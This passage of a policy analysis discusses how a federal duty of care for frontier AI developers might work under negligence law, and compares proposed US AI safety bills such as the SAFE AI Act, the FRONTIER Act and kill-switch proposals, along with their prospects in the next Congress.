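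Under the state laws, the developer must report the incident, but it has followed its framework, and an Illinois auditor would confirm this. Under a duty of care, whether the developer is at fault depends on what it knew or should have known. If no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed the jailbreak, the developer was not careless, however large the damage. If an engineer reported the technique two weeks before release, and managers went ahead because the framework did not require them to stop, the developer probably broke its duty. The same would be true if no criminal had used the technique, so officials could act on near misses.

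Courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings off the New Jersey coast and lost the coal barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an appeals court held the tugs' owners liable in 1932 because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. With only about five frontier developers, "industry practice" could mean little more than what a few hurried competitors have chosen to do.

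A more recent case is closer to the example. In 2010 an orca killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida, and workplace safety officials cited the company under the general duty. SeaWorld had detailed protocols and trained its staff to read the animals' behaviour. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the citation by two votes to one, finding that these measures were not enough because the company knew of the danger and could have used barriers or kept trainers at a distance.

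To judge that, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the tugboat decision, put this as a formula in 1947. In modern terms, failing to take a precaution is careless if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose fixing the filter would have delayed the model by three weeks and cost $60 million. If the fix would have cut the chance of a $5 billion blackout by 1.5 percentage points, it was worth $75 million, and the developer should have made it. With a reduction of only one point, it was worth $50 million, and the developer could defend the release. Nobody can measure the chance of such an attack to within half a point, so in a close case the formula mostly shows what the two sides disagree about.

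It is still a better test than the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, because it would not let a very profitable model skip a cheap safeguard.

Hindsight makes these judgments harsher. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of people who considered a flood precaution beforehand thought a city should pay for it. Among people who learned that the flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been wrong not to pay for it. This is a good reason to examine a developer's precautions before release, not only after a disaster. The Secretary's power to demand proof would have allowed such early examination.

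### Who would decide what is reasonable

The Commerce Secretary would have made the first judgment, and a federal court might have reviewed it, with the closeness of that review depending on the statute. Congress could let Commerce define reasonable care by regulation. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that a word such as "reasonable" can give an agency some latitude, while telling judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Without such regulations, judges would define reasonable care case by case, which would take years and might produce only a handful of rulings.

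The burden of proof may matter more than the definition. Nobody can yet demonstrate how often a developer's safeguards will fail, so the developer would struggle to prove that they were reasonable, and the government would struggle to prove that they weren't. Until test methods improve, whichever side has the burden will lose many of the close cases.

Congress could reduce the uncertainty by combining the two methods. Commerce could publish a short list of precautions, such as minimum protection for model weights, and treat a developer that skipped one as careless unless it could justify the omission. Completing the list would count in a developer's favour, but the developer would still have to respond to any danger it knew about. This would also partly meet the coalition's demand for government standards.

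### How the duty would relate to lawsuits

Developers already owe a duty of care under ordinary state negligence law. A plaintiff must show that the company was careless and that this caused an injury, and a jury usually decides what was reasonable. A federal duty would add a regulator that can act before anyone is hurt. That matters for catastrophic risk because the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $10 billion loses the same $10 billion whether it causes $20 billion in damage or $1 trillion. When a criminal carries out an attack with a model's help, victims may also find it hard to prove that the help made the difference.

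It was unclear whether the senators' plan would have let victims sue for a breach of the federal duty. Even if it did not, a plaintiff in a state court could cite the breach as evidence of negligence. In 2008, however, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also blocked ordinary negligence suits. The plan's preemption clause, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own "laws" on AI risks, might have done the same unless Congress wrote an exception.

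InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's proposal to keep existing liability alongside new safety rules. That proposal would need such an exception. Developers can object that continued liability leaves them no way to be sure they have done enough. But regulators learn of new dangers late, and a company that could not be sued once it had met the official standard would have little reason to do more.

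### The SAFE AI Act outline

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) released the outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

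| | SAFE AI Act, as its sponsors announced it | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier models | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies above revenue and spending thresholds |
| Outside review | An outside check of developers' work | Yearly compliance audit; continuing adequacy assessment for the largest developers |
| Penalties | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million a day for most violations |
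| Emergency power | To stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" | To restrict models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| State law | Stricter state laws stand | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

The sponsors' announcement gives no coverage threshold or penalty amounts. Those figures will determine whether the act covers startups as well as large companies, and whether its fines would deter the richest ones.

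Maloy said that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. If the bill follows that principle, the outside check would come before general release, which the FRONTIER Act does not require. However, a release to selected partners might not count as wide use, and internal use, where the summer's break-ins began, would not. The announcement also does not specify who would choose and pay the outside reviewers, arrangements that affected the results of the Gujarat audits.

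The emergency wording may be narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, because a distant danger could meet that act's loose definition of an imminent risk but would be hard to call immediate. It may also be broader, because a danger can be serious without threatening 50 people or $1 billion in property. The sponsors promise due process but do not say how soon a court could review an order.

On state law, Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support is significant because many Republicans have wanted to override state AI laws. It also fits Utah's politics. The state's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called in September for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports.

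The sponsors released draft text on December 2, according to a statement from Beyer carried by Targeted News Service. It is still a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff (D-CA). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill goes furthest, because it would require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican among its announced leaders, since Jay Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes.

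### Prospects in the next Congress

In January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They don't yet agree on a bill. In early December, AP found no consensus on which ideas to include in final legislation or whether federal rules should override state ones.

They also disagree about who should write it. Hakeem Jeffries (D-NY), who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen (D-MD) backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the December 1 leadership election to Chuck Schumer (D-NY), who has not taken a position.

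Congressional committees tend to give power to the departments they oversee, so the choice of committee affects what a law contains. The SAFE AI Act would put the Commerce Department in charge. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which is before the House Homeland Security Committee, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast notes that Lieu's bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that preceded the bill. Cantwell is in line to take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz, which would strengthen the case for testing at the national laboratories.

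Trump is a larger obstacle. In September he called concerns about AI a "HOAX" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a president with a high IQ (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). His administration has acted with less hostility than those remarks suggest. Two weeks later he signed the accord on outside audits, and a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. Trump might therefore accept a law that requires audits, particularly if it gave him credit or overrode some state laws.

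If he did not, the arithmetic would be difficult:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 31 |

The override figures assume that every member votes. Support from four Republican senators looks achievable, since Josh Hawley has sponsored a testing bill and Thune and Cruz spent part of September negotiating one. Thune said then that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race. Senate Democrats could also change the rules to end the filibuster by majority vote, but that would not help override a veto.

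It is much harder to find 11 senators and 31 representatives willing to defy their own president. Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, after he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020. The House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13, mostly because members wanted the rest of the bill. Supporters of AI safety rules could likewise try attaching those rules to legislation that Trump's party needs. Members of both parties are already trying to add restrictions on chip exports to this year's defence bill.

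Republicans would probably want concessions in return for their votes. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which dealt with children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Many Republicans and most of the industry would also want preemption, which Democrats have just dropped from their leading bills. Democrats have some leverage through the states. They won full control of six more state governments in November, and each new state law would give developers another reason to accept a federal one.

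Some members do not want to wait for January, including Lieu, who wants Congress to pass his kill switch bill in the lame duck session. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy (R-LA), who has a bill for a kill switch that companies would control, thought in September that any AI law was unlikely even in that session. If a bill reaches Trump within about ten days of the end of this Congress on January 3, he can also block it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress will have no chance to override him.
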